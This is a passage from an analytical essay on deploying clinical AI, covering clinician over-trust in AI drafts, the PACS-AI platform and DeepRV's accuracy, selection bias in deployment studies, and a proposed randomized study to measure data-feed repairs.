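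Zhang, Budhdeo and colleagues (2022), in *Moving towards vertically integrated artificial intelligence development*, blame earlier failures partly on data and infrastructure, but also on tools that added too little to everyday work. A hospital might drop an accurate messaging tool because patients ignore the messages, or a good summary tool because its EHR now includes one. It is hard to say how often this happens because, as Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) note in *Do It Right!*, researchers in clinical informatics rarely publish failed projects. Researchers who study business software have reported many more failures, which they most often blame on poor management. *Do It Right!* covers software that extracts information from clinical text and excludes text generation.

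Clinicians can also cancel out a repair by checking less carefully. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 drafts and clinicians catch 60, leaving 40 in the signed notes. The hospital then fixes the data feed, which halves the errors to 50. If the drafts now look so reliable that clinicians catch only 10, the signed notes still contain 40 errors. This is a realistic concern, since the residents at NYU Langone left extra invented content in AI drafts. A hospital therefore needs to count errors in both the drafts and the signed notes.

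### Was model performance rarely the problem?

Kadoury and colleagues conclude from their work with PACS-AI that "the limiting factor was rarely model performance." They blame the lack of infrastructure to deploy, monitor and correct models. Their experience partly supports this. All 92 failed jobs in Montreal stopped before a model ran, and several models in the registry couldn't work because files were missing. Once the platform was in place, the team could add a second model, DeepRV, by changing the configuration.

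DeepRV, which estimates how well the right side of the heart pumps, also has a weakness that better infrastructure won't fix. Heart attacks from a blocked right coronary artery are a common cause of failure on that side, but for these patients the model's area under the curve was 0.55, close to chance. The paper also gives two very different figures for heart-attack patients, 0.83 for the 82 in a prospective test and 0.65 overall, without explaining the difference. Only about 28% of the patients DeepRV flags have a problem on the right side. It can still be useful because it is much better at ruling out a problem, and cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.6% when they used it.

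Clinicians' complaints also support this. Of the 140 negative ratings in Montreal, 74 were for missed findings or disagreements about measurements, compared with 33 for speed or the wrong series or side. Some of the 74 may have had other causes, such as poor images.

The sample of models is also selective. Only CathEF and DeepRV have completed prospective deployment on the platform. A model that performs badly in early tests never reaches deployment, so a team that studies deployed models will mostly see obstacles other than poor model performance.

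This conclusion comes from the people who built PACS-AI. The platform is open source, which limits the commercial motive, but Robert Avram, who conceived it and wrote the paper's first draft, is a co-inventor on a pending patent application for automated angiogram analysis. The conclusion is reasonable for getting a working predictive model into a hospital, but much less convincing for generated text, because none of the report-writing models the paper lists, including MedGemma and BrainGPT, has completed prospective validation on the platform.

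### The comparison nobody has made

No study seems to have compared hospitals that made these repairs with similar hospitals that didn't. The PACS-AI paper covers only hospitals that installed the system. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed peer-reviewed studies of clinical AI after development and found only 18, few of which directly monitored a system in live use. The review excluded preprints and hospitals' own reports, so it may have missed relevant work. The problems it describes include excessive trust in AI output, extra work for staff and tools that didn't fit clinical routines.

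Comparing hospitals could mislead, because a hospital that can afford a careful data feed probably also has more technical staff and a better model. A fairer test would introduce the repaired feed on different wards in random order, with the same model and error checker throughout. If the repair reduced the share of faulty notes from 31.3% to 24.8%, as connecting the scribes to records might have done, a study would need about 750 notes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if many notes came from the same few doctors.

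Reviewers in such a study should check each output twice, first against the text the model received and then against the full chart. A claim that contradicts the model's input is the model's mistake, while one that contradicts only the chart suggests a fault in the data path. Patterson and colleagues warn that when reviewers can see more of the record than the software can, the results make it harder to see where the software fails. Separate checks would avoid this problem and show how many errors each kind of repair could prevent.
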